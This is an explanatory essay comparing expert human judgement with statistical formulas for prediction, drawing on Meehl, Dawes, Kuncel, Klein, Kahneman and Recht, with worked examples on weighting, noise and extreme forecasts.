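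Other reviews have found gaps of similar size. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) gathered 67 studies from 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. Formulas were 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards. For violent or criminal behaviour they were 17% more accurate, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of the risk that someone would offend. Scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgement did, even when the researchers allowed for the risk of bias in the studies.

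The gap is larger in hiring, at least for some outcomes. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. For job performance, formulas had an average validity of 0.44 and experts 0.28, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information about the applicants. The formulas also led by 0.15 for success in training, 0.10 for students' grades and 0.06 for promotion. For other measures of academic success, such as finishing a degree, the two were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

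Many of these studies tested a formula on the same people used to fit it, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected the results in two ways. The stricter correction estimates how well weights from one sample would predict outcomes for the next batch of applicants. It eliminated the formulas' advantage for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse it. They treat this estimate as a lower bound because an employer can keep refining the weights. An employer who fits a formula once to a small sample and never updates it should expect results close to the lower bound.

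The exceptions that Dawes and colleagues mention are mostly medical studies in which the doctors had examined the patients and the formula used only data from the chart.

### Random weights

The record shows that formulas usually do better, but not why. Bowman and Goldberg argued that a model of a judge succeeds because it keeps the judge's policy but applies it consistently. Dawes had given the same explanation in 1971, but wrote "I was wrong" a year later.

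Until then, researchers had compared each judge with the model of that judge, but nobody had compared the model with a formula whose weights were chosen at random. If a model of the judge works by extracting the judge's expertise, the judge's weights should predict better than random ones.

Dawes had a research assistant run this test, and he and Corrigan published it in 1974. They put the cues for each task on a common scale and reversed cues where necessary so that a higher value meant a higher predicted outcome. For each cue, they drew a random number from a normal distribution and used its absolute value as the weight. They built 10,000 such formulas for each task and averaged their validities.

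Dawes gives results for five tasks. In two of them, groups of graduate students, 80 in Illinois and 41 in Oregon, predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 Illinois psychology students from ten cues, such as test scores, college grades and ratings by other students. The other three used Goldberg's psychiatric patients, the Oregon admissions data, and the ellipses whose worth people learned to judge.

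| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
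| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judge's own weights on two tasks and clearly better on two more. The judge's weights were clearly better only for the ellipses, the one task in which judges learned the right answer after every trial and so had a real chance to work out how much each cue mattered. On the other four tasks, nearly all of the gain from replacing the judge with a model remains when the model uses random weights instead of the judge's, and on two of them the gain more than doubles.

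These results give little support to one part of the consistency argument, the idea that the judge has found a good policy. The random formulas keep only the experts' list of cues and the direction of each one. It is still true that judges lose accuracy by treating similar cases differently, because a random formula's main advantage over them is that it treats every case alike.

Equal weights beat the model of the judge on all five tasks, by 0.03 to 0.23. They also need no record of past judgements, so a bank seems to have little reason to model its loan officers when it could ask them which figures they look at and add those up.

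For the psychiatric patients, fitted weights reached 0.46, well ahead of equal weights at 0.34 and random weights at 0.30. Bishop and Trout therefore go too far when they write that random formulas were as reliable as those with the best weights. The choice of cues also mattered a great deal for these patients. Goldberg's unweighted formula reached 0.44 with five well-chosen scores, compared with 0.34 for equal weights on all 11.

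The same division of labour can settle a dispute even when there is no outcome to predict. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse injuries. Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. The answers were stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

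### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose two uncorrelated cues, *X* and *Y*, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formulas *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* each give double weight to a different cue. The average product of the two formulas is 4, because the *X*² and *Y*² terms each contribute 2 and the *XY* terms average zero. Each formula has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

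If *X* + 2*Y* is the best possible formula, the validity of any other weighted sum is the best formula's validity multiplied by the correlation between the two sums (*G* · *R*ₑ in the lens model equation). Suppose the best formula has a validity of 0.50. Equal weights, whose sum has a correlation of 0.95 with the best one, then give 0.47, and reversed weights (2*X* + *Y*) give 0.40. A judge who applied the best weights with a consistency of 0.80, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, would also get 0.40, unless the inconsistencies reflected some knowledge.

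Decision theorists call this a *flat maximum*. On a graph of accuracy against weights, the curve is nearly level around its peak, so weights that are only roughly right lose little accuracy. The curve is even flatter when the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, the two lopsided formulas have a correlation of 0.93.

A formula with equal weights also does better than random formulas do on average. Averaging thousands of random formulas produces equal weights, and pooling helps formulas just as it helped Goldberg's 29 clinicians.

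This explains why one weighted sum is about as good as another, but not why a weighted sum should suit the problem. Dawes argues that in most of these tasks, a higher value of a given cue shifts the prediction in the same direction whatever the other cues are. A higher score on the schizophrenia scale, for example, makes psychosis more likely for any patient. When every cue works like this, a sum is a good approximation even if the true relationship is more complicated. Errors in measuring the cues also make a sum fit better. Suppose patients are in danger only if two readings are both above a threshold. On a graph of the two readings, the danger zone has a right-angled corner. If the tests are inaccurate, some patients who appear to be just inside the corner are really outside it, and the best boundary becomes a curve. As the errors grow, the curve comes close to a straight line, which is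 the kind of boundary a weighted sum gives.

Fitting the weights to outcomes is worthwhile only with enough data. Dawes says this takes 15 to 20 cases per cue, and that with fewer, equal weights tend to do better on new cases. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per cue, and the fitted weights easily outperformed equal weights. The Illinois data had nine students per cue, and the fitted weights' correlation with outcomes fell from 0.69 for the students used to fit them to 0.57 for others, just below the 0.60 for equal weights.

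Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation does not reflect how serious particular mistakes are, such as turning away a good student. Dawes replied that an admissions committee has a fixed number of places and only needs to rank the applicants, and that a correlation is a good measure of how well it does so. That is a good answer for choosing among candidates, but it is less help to a bail judge with one defendant, because someone must first use outcome data to turn the sum of the cues into a probability of failing to appear.

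### When the weights do matter

The flat maximum depends on getting the direction of each cue right. If the outcome follows *X* + *Y* and someone has *Y* backwards, they compute *X* − *Y*, which is uncorrelated with *X* + *Y*.

It also fails when the cues are negatively correlated. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* is (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*). At *r* = −0.5 it is 0.50, and at *r* = −0.8 it is zero, so one total doesn't help predict the other. Selection can produce such cues. If a college admits people with low test scores only when their grades are excellent, scores and grades will tend to be negatively correlated among its students, and the relative weights will matter much more for them than for the whole pool of applicants.

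Some outcomes depend on how cues combine, in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent. Suppose talkative people do well in jobs with the public and quiet people do well working alone, and a firm with equal numbers of each kind of person and job assigns them at random. Neither talkativeness nor the type of job predicts performance, and neither does any weighted sum of the two. An expert who knows this pattern can fix the formula by adding a cue for whether the person suits the job. Similarly, if the middle of a cue's range is best, as with body temperature, the formula can use the distance from normal instead.

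Milder interactions between variables barely reduce the accuracy of a simple sum. The experimenters calculated the worth of each ellipse by multiplying its size, shape and colour values in pairs and adding the products, yet the sum of the three values had a correlation of 0.97 with that worth.

### The loan officers

When Dawes wrote in 1979, he knew of only one published study in which models of judges had failed to outperform the judges themselves, Libby's 1976 study of bankruptcy. Libby asked 43 loan officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large banks in Philadelphia, to pick out the 30 firms of 60 that would fail within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. On average, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly (74%) and the models of the officers 43.3 (72%), a small but statistically significant difference. Libby suggested that his judges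 were unusually skilled and that bankruptcy is an unusually clear outcome.

Goldberg's reanalysis reversed Libby's result by changing only the scale of the skewed ratios. A loan officer probably reads a ratio 50 times the usual size as "very high", whereas a weighted sum of the raw figures counts it 50 times as much as a usual one. Goldberg rescaled the ratios after seeing Libby's result, so his analysis is a weaker test than one planned in advance, though statisticians routinely treat skewed figures this way. Either way, the dispute supports Meehl and Dawes's view that much depends on coding the cues well.

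Both sides were arguing about a small difference between two mediocre methods. Dawes reports that formulas fitted to actual bankruptcies correctly classified about 78% of new firms, and that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 48 of Libby's 60 firms, or 80%. The 80% may overstate the ratio's accuracy if he chose the ratio from several candidates after seeing which firms had failed.

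### Random weights against hiring experts

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) extended the test using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed each candidate through interviews, tests and group exercises, rated them on seven qualities such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The outcome measure was the supervisor's later rating of the person's work.

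Yu and Kuncel compared the overall rating with formulas that combined the same seven ratings. In one simulation, they applied a single set of random positive weights to every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate a completely inconsistent judge. They ran each simulation 10,000 times. The table compares the average validities with those of the experts, a plain sum and the best weights.

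| Sample | Experts | New random weights for each candidate | One random set for everyone | Plain sum | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Food retailer, 1980–88, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 1989–99, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Applying the same random weights to every candidate, instead of changing them for each one, roughly doubled the validity in all three samples. At the food retailer, all 10,000 fixed sets of weights beat the experts in both samples, and the experts did about as well as weights that changed at random. At the financial firm, 77% of the fixed sets beat the experts, but the average margin was only 0.01.

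A validity of 0.16 does not show that the food retailer's assessors combined the ratings at random. It could equally come from assessors who followed stable but poor policies, or who differed from one another in what they looked for. Yu and Kuncel could not separate these possibilities, because each assessor had seen only about 11 candidates on average. Random weights also produce errors that no assessor would make in quite the same way. If the ratings are all positive, as they usually are, a candidate who happens to draw seven large weights gets a high total whatever his or her qualities.

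The comparison may also be unfair to the experts in the same way as the Oregon admissions data, if the overall rating helped decide who got the job. Only people who were hired had a supervisor to rate them.

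## The case for human judgement: facts the formula does not have

A formula that adds up seven ratings gives the same total to any two candidates with the same seven ratings, however much they differ in other ways. Defenders of expert judgement argue from those other differences. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the American psychologist Gordon Allport, who made this argument in 1942. Allport thought that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that the young man will either reoffend or not, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in his case could say which. The young man's chances, in Allport's view, depend on "the pattern of his life" and cannot be worked out from other people's records.

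Allport was right that extra facts can move a probability a long way. Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as an example. An insurer would start with the death rate for white men of 75, raise it for his damaged heart valve, lower it for his daily five-mile walk, and raise it again for his thickened heart muscle. Each figure is a correct rate for some group of men. But the groups shrink quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts already divide men into 1,024 groups, and nobody ever reaches Allport's full list of causes. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill pointed out in 1952 that doctors also rely on what happened to earlier patients, even if there were only two or three, so they would have no basis for choosing a treatment if every patient were wholly unique.

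Probabilities still matter when something happens only once. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once, choosing between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. He will choose the one with one bullet.

Allport's argument survives only as a claim about information. An expert who meets the delinquent may notice facts that place the delinquent in a smaller and more informative group than the formula's cues can.

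Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist who answered Meehl in 1958 and again in 1970, thought the comparisons were unfair. Before anyone can combine the facts, someone has to study what the outcome depends on, decide which traits matter and find ways to measure them. Holt objected that the clinicians in many studies had to guess an outcome they had never studied, while the formula came from an analysis of earlier cases. He called this "naive" clinical prediction and wanted formulas compared with "sophisticated" clinicians, who had studied the outcome. He also thought that a clinician's main job was to understand a person, which a forecast of college grades hardly tests.

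Meehl had raised similar doubts. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reproduces passages from his book, he complained that researchers knew too little about the skill of the clinicians they tested, one of whom was described only as a Bavarian physician. Nearly all the studies also predicted either success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a psychosis.

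Forty years later, Grove and Meehl were less patient with such objections. They argued that most working clinicians get little feedback on their predictions, so a patient is likely to meet a naive one. Experiments that gave clinicians feedback had mixed results, and a statistician can use the same feedback to improve the formula. Clinicians also spend patients' and taxpayers' money on their decisions, and the studies tested whether their understanding improved those decisions. This is a good answer for a typical clinic, but it applies less to work in which people find out within minutes whether they were right.

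### Experts who recognise what is happening

Firefighting is work of that kind. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 points in these incidents at which the officer could have done something else. They had expected to hear how officers chose between options, but the officers compared options at only 18 of these points. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what it called for, usually in less than a minute.

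Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls that the first commander he interviewed could not think of any decision he had ever made. The man said he just followed the procedures. When Klein asked to see the manuals, the man told him the procedures were not written down.

In one incident, a fire officer led his crew into a burning house and found what seemed to be the source of the fire in the kitchen, at the back. The crew sprayed it, but the water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and they sprayed it again, but the fire kept flaring up. The living room was also hot, and the house had become very quiet. The officer did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, and he had had no reason to think the house had a basement.

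The officer attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed a mismatch. According to the retelling by Code7700 (2015), a website for pilots, a small kitchen fire should be noisy, and it should not keep coming back or make the next room so hot. A fire under the floor explains all three oddities, since the water was not reaching it and its heat rose while much of its noise stayed below. Klein argues that experts learn from experience what should happen next, so they notice when it doesn't.

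A list of cues drawn up in advance would probably not have saved that crew. But we can't learn from one story how often such feelings are right. Klein and colleagues chose incidents that were unusual or dangerous, relied on the officers' memories, and did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. Nobody counted the times when an uneasy officer pulled the crew out and the floor did not collapse.

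Research on nurses comes closer to showing that this kind of knowledge is real. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how, so the researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers then taught the signs to new nurses. The original nurses had information that nobody had recorded, but once the researchers wrote it down, anyone building a formula could use it too.

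### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example in favour of the expert. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would reject the equation's prediction, and Meehl agreed that they should.

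Researchers leave such facts out of formulas because each one is rare. Grove and Meehl concede that they can still be important, since there may be a great many of them and together they could affect a sizeable share of patients.

They doubt, however, that most departures from a formula resemble the broken-leg case. That exception is safe because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts don't go to the cinema. A parole board that sets aside a formula because a prisoner seems sorry may be wrong both about his remorse and about what remorse predicts.

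Meehl, whose 1954 book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word", would accept claims to special insight only if someone kept count. When clinicians say that a case is different, or that they feel surer than usual, we should look up how often they were right when they said so before. If they did worse than the formula on those occasions, we should ignore them.

Grove and Meehl use overall accuracy to infer how often clinicians are right when they disagree with a formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and agree on 80. They get the same number of those 80 right, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the clinician is right on 12 of the 20, she makes four more correct predictions than the formula overall. Clinicians in the published studies were rarely more accurate than the formula, so Grove and Meehl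 conclude that clinicians tend to be wrong when they disagree with one. That follows for the studies in which the formula was clearly more accurate. But in nearly half of the studies the two were about equally accurate, so the clinicians must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements.

Often the clinician disagrees with the formula not because she has spotted a broken leg but because she has weighed the usual facts badly, or differently from last time. Suppose that in four of 20 disagreements she has spotted a real broken leg and is right every time, and that in the other 16 she is right five times. She is right in nine cases overall and the formula in 11, but if she departed from the formula only in those four cases, she would be right in 15. The totals therefore don't show that she should always follow the formula. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians might learn to depart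 from a formula only for clear broken legs, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

A clinician who follows this advice has to know which of her hunches are good. Kahneman and Klein approached this problem from opposite sides. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and each time he felt sure that he knew how the candidate would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as certain afterwards. Klein had spent his career with experts whose intuitions worked. The two expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed that how sure people feel is a poor guide to whether they are right. The work people do and how they learned it are better guides.

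They set two conditions. The environment must be regular, with dependable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very likely gives early signs. By contrast, if public information could predict a company's share price, the price would already reflect it, so nobody can learn to predict the price from that information. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where good players still lose hands.

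Kahneman and Klein draw on James Shanteau's 1992 review, which sorted occupations by how well experienced people did their work. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are expert at some parts of their work but not others. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

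Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. Bail judges get feedback that is one-sided rather than false, since they never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released.

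An expert who meets the two conditions may still be less accurate than a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, whereas Meehl's followers apply a harder test by comparing them with the best available formula. Experienced clinicians can do better than beginners and still do worse than a weighted sum. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to clearly outperform people in two situations. When the cues are weak, people overlook them or use them inconsistently. When the cues are nearly perfect, people do worse only because their attention lapses, which is why automatic trains work well at airports.

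Building a formula also requires a trustworthy list of cues, an outcome that can be measured reliably, many similar past cases, enough use to justify the cost, and circumstances that will not change too soon. Firefighting meets few of these requirements, so the fire officers had no formula to compete with. Bail and hiring decisions come much closer to meeting them, and Shanteau found that experienced people perform poorly in these kinds of work.

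### Why the best rule is a statistical one

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence that formulas predict better but thinks it should surprise nobody, because the rules of Meehl's comparison come close to deciding the winner. The outcome must be one of a short list, such as reoffending or not. The person and the formula must use the same recorded facts. Each prediction is scored by a method chosen beforehand, and the best average score wins.

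Recht begins the proof by grouping cases that have identical recorded facts. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and record, and 20 of them fail to appear in court. Nothing in the file separates the 20 from the 80, so anyone with only the file can either give all 100 the same prediction or vary it for no good reason.

Now score the predictions. Let *q* be the share of the group that fails to appear, here 0.2, and let *p* be the predicted probability. A common method, the Brier score, counts the outcome as 1 if the defendant fails to appear and 0 if not, and squares the gap between that and *p*. A lower score is better. The group's average score is:

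*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The best prediction for every defendant in the group is therefore the group's rate, 0.2, which scores 0.16. Predicting 0.3 for everyone scores 0.17, and so does a bail judge who predicts 0.1 on some days and 0.3 on others.

The overall average is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by their size. So the best set of predictions is a table of each group's rate. The best prediction may be different under other ways of scoring, but it still depends only on the group's rate. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, because the choice of score determines the best procedure.

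In practice, nobody knows the rates for future defendants. The rates among past defendants are a good estimate if the new defendants resemble the old ones. If the new defendants are completely different, the bail judge's experience doesn't help either.

The same reasoning covers outcomes that are quantities, such as days in hospital. The average outcome among all cases with the same cues is called the *conditional average*, and it has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction that uses only those cues. This follows from the error equation given earlier, where *μ* is that average. For any one chart, bias and noise are both zero only if every prediction equals *μ*, and no prediction can reduce the third term, the variance in the outcomes themselves. If patients with a certain chart stay for 10 days on average, 10 is therefore the best prediction for each of them, even though many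 will stay for 7 or 13.

If only exact hits counted, the best prediction would be a different number, the most common length of stay for patients with the same chart. It is also fixed for each chart, and someone who has only the chart cannot expect more exact hits by varying their answers than by always giving that number.

### How a person can still do better

A person can beat the conditional average on a single case by luck, but can therefore beat it over many cases only with private information. Among patients with identical charts, the person's predictions have to rise and fall with the outcomes, and nothing in the chart can make them do that.

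People can also do better than a formula that uses the same facts, because real formulas fall short of the conditional average. A formula may have the wrong form, like a weighted sum that cannot represent how two cues work together, or it may have been fitted to too few cases.

Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test profiles that the formulas used, so whatever they knew beyond their own weighted sums probably came from patterns in the scores that a weighted sum cannot express. With enough data, a statistician could fit a more flexible formula that includes those patterns. The magistrates of Harris County, however, knew facts such as charges in another county, which no formula could use until someone added them to the database.

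That kind of advantage may be shrinking. When Meehl looked back on his book in 1986, computers could barely read printed characters. Recht notes that hospitals now keep detailed electronic records and that language models can process them. A model can use what a patient tells a nurse once the nurse types it in.

Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain theirs, whereas medical risk scores become ineffective within years but can go unchanged for decades. A doctor who has noticed that her patients have changed may make better predictions than an old score, even from the same chart. Grove and Meehl would reply that a doctor's experience also goes out of date.

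### Does the average matter?

Recht calls Meehl's comparison a rigged game, but this seems to go too far for two reasons. The proof applies to the best possible rule when both sides have the same facts. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the clinicians had more facts than the formula, and many of the formulas were crude. The proof therefore did not rule out a win for the clinicians, and the fact that they seldom won is a real finding about people.

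The other reason is that many institutions ought to care about averages. A court that hears thousands of bail cases a year wants fewer missed hearings and fewer people jailed needlessly, and a rule that predicts better on average can help it achieve both. Individuals have reason to care about averages too. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often a risky operation succeeds, and a doctor who replies that the patient is unique and should not want to be a mere statistic, an answer few patients would accept.

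Recht has a stronger argument when he asks what goes into the average. He writes that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. For example, if a court scores bail decisions only by missed hearings, the score doesn't count the job that a defendant loses while in jail. A bail judge who considers the job may score worse and still decide better. The court could add jobs to the score, but then Recht's argument applies again and the best procedure is once more a rule. His objection is strongest where people cannot agree on what to count, or where the question has no short list of answers. Meehl never claimed that formulas should take over in those cases, and he thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

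Klein worries about a case in between, in which child-protection workers must decide whether to leave a child with parents who may be dangerous. Because the job pays badly and few people stay long enough to become experts, agencies are tempted to use a checklist instead. Klein thinks some of the criteria on such lists are useful, but he does not want to lose the caseworker who senses menace in how the parents treat the child. Grove and Meehl would have her rate the menace on a scale and enter the rating in the formula, since they accept a skilled observer's impressions as cues. The formula would then include her sense of menace, but it would still miss anything that nobody thought to ask about, like a fire in the basement.

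## Does inconsistency produce more excellent answers?

A caseworker who senses a danger that no checklist covers may save a child, and on another day may sense danger where there is none. Stories like this suggest that because people vary more than formulas do, they make more bad mistakes but also more excellent judgements. Berkeley Dietvorst of the Chicago Booth business school studies how people choose between human and algorithmic forecasts. The school quotes him explaining that human forecasters appeal to people because they are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything".

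Whether the bargain exists depends on where the variation comes from, and a small calculation shows how much difference that makes.

### Two house appraisers

Suppose a model predicts house sale prices. Its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $10,000. In this example, a prediction is near-perfect if it comes within $1,000 of the sale price, and an error is gross if it exceeds $30,000.

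Adam, an appraiser, starts from the model's prediction, but his mood and the last house he saw add random noise with a standard deviation of $10,000. Independent variances add, so his errors have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 thousand dollars. Another appraiser, Beth, has private information about one sale in ten, perhaps because she has heard what the buyer offered. Her errors have a standard deviation of $1,000 in those sales and $18,000 in the rest.

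| | Model | Adam (noise only) | Beth (private information in 10% of sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect predictions | 8.0% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| Gross errors | 0.3% | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Mean squared error (thousands of dollars, squared) | 100 | 200 | 292 |

Adam's inconsistency gives him about 12 times as many gross errors as the model, and also fewer near-perfect predictions. Suppose, for example, that noise raises his prediction for one house by $5,000. He is then within $1,000 of the truth only if the model's prediction was between $4,000 and $6,000 too low. The model's errors are most often close to zero, so fewer of them fall in that range than within $1,000 of zero. The same is true for any amount of noise in either direction.

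Beth is worse than the model on average and makes far more gross errors, but she also makes more near-perfect predictions. Surprisingly little private information can produce this pattern. With the same errors as in the table, she would need inside knowledge of 5.5% of sales to match the model's share of near-perfect predictions, and of 69% to match its mean squared error.

But her near-perfect predictions come mostly from the sales she knows about, not from her inconsistency. Those sales account for 6.8 percentage points of her 10.8% rate. Her inconsistency lowers that rate, which would be 14.0% if she were as accurate as the model on the other sales.

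In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, facts from the applications of real business students and asked them to predict each student's percentile in the class. There were ten forecasts to make, and each one within 5 percentiles earned $1. People's own forecasts were worth $1.38 on average and those of a statistical model with the same facts were worth $1.78, so people were within 5 percentiles for 14% of the students and the model for 18%. Answering "50" every time would have been that close for roughly 10%.

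Like Adam, the participants had no information that the model lacked, so the experiment can't show how well an admissions officer who had met the applicants would have done.

### When the average is a poor guess

The calculation for Adam assumes that the model's most common error is zero. That isn't always true of a model that predicts averages. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with the high numbers more common. The mean of the distribution is 3.2, the median 4 and the mode, or most common value, 5. The best prediction depends on the goal:

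- 3.2 gives the smallest average squared error.
- 4 gives the smallest average error.
- 5 is exactly right most often.
- 2.5 keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be.

Most statistical models minimise squared error, so a typical model would predict 3.2 and never be exactly right. Anyone who guesses whole numbers at random will sometimes beat it.

One of Dietvorst's experiments contains a purer case, in which noise did produce excellent answers. A "number machine" combined three inputs with fixed weights, then added or subtracted 1 at random. A model that predicted the weighted sum was always off by 1. Another version of the model also added or subtracted 1 at random, so it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. The noise raised the share of exact answers from zero to a half, left the average error unchanged and doubled the mean squared error.

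Yet a model that always added 1 would have been exactly right just as often, without any randomness. The noisy model in the experiment beat a consistent model with a different goal.

Noise can also make a biased formula more likely to give a very accurate answer. Suppose a formula's house prices are too high by $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000. It will almost never come within $1,000 of the truth. If an appraiser adds noise with a standard deviation of $10,000 to the formula's prices, about 5% of them will be that close. Subtracting $10,000 from every price instead of adding noise would raise the figure to 38%.

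### Calling the extremes

Models that predict averages also rarely forecast extreme outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from a factor forecasters could know in advance, and the rest was chance. The best forecast, the average outcome given what is known, varies much less than the outcomes. About 5% of outcomes are above 1.64, but only 0.2% of the best forecasts are.

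A judge could start from the best forecast and add noise until her forecasts are as spread out as the outcomes. Her mean squared error would be 1.33, twice that of the best forecast. When the outcome is exactly average, she would come within 0.1 of it 8% of the time, compared with 17% for the best forecast. But when the outcome is 2, which is unusually high, the noise would make her ten times as likely as the best forecast to come that close (3% compared with 0.3%). She would still make fewer near-perfect judgements overall.

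She forecasts a value above 1.64 for about 16% of the outcomes that turn out that high, while the best forecast does so for under 3%. But she also raises many false alarms. When she forecasts a value above 1.64, the outcome stays below that level about 84% of the time, compared with about 42% for the best forecast, which goes that high much less often.

People who check forecasts only after something extreme has happened never see the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues compared the best forecast with that of an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best forecast, but among the highest 5% of outcomes the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which someone asks whether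 the forecast had predicted it. If the shop checks its forecasts only on such days, they will look too low even if they are sound, and a forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate.

After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and an official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

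Lerch and colleagues show that the distortion disappears if we group cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For a judge known for spotting hits, that means looking up every time she predicted one. Meehl asked for the same kind of record when clinicians claimed special insight.

The selection also affects which people become famous. If half the forecasters in a profession always give the best forecast in the simulation and the other half are as noisy as the judge above, about six in seven of those who correctly predict an outcome above 1.64 will be noisy. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that someone who accurately predicts an extreme event is likely to be relying on intuition, because people who use all the available information seldom make such predictions. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and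 professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the experts who had made a big, correct prediction against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

### With enough judges, somebody is right

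Human judgement can also look brilliant on a single case because many people judged it. Suppose 29 appraisers, the number of clinicians in Goldberg's study, are all like Adam. Each starts from the model's prediction and adds independent noise. Each is within $1,000 of the sale price in 5.6% of sales, less often than the model, but at least one of the 29 is that close in about 76% of sales.

After a sale, some appraiser can nearly always say they saw what the model missed, but it is usually a different appraiser each time. Judging whether any appraiser is reliably better than the rest requires long records, and luck affects those too.

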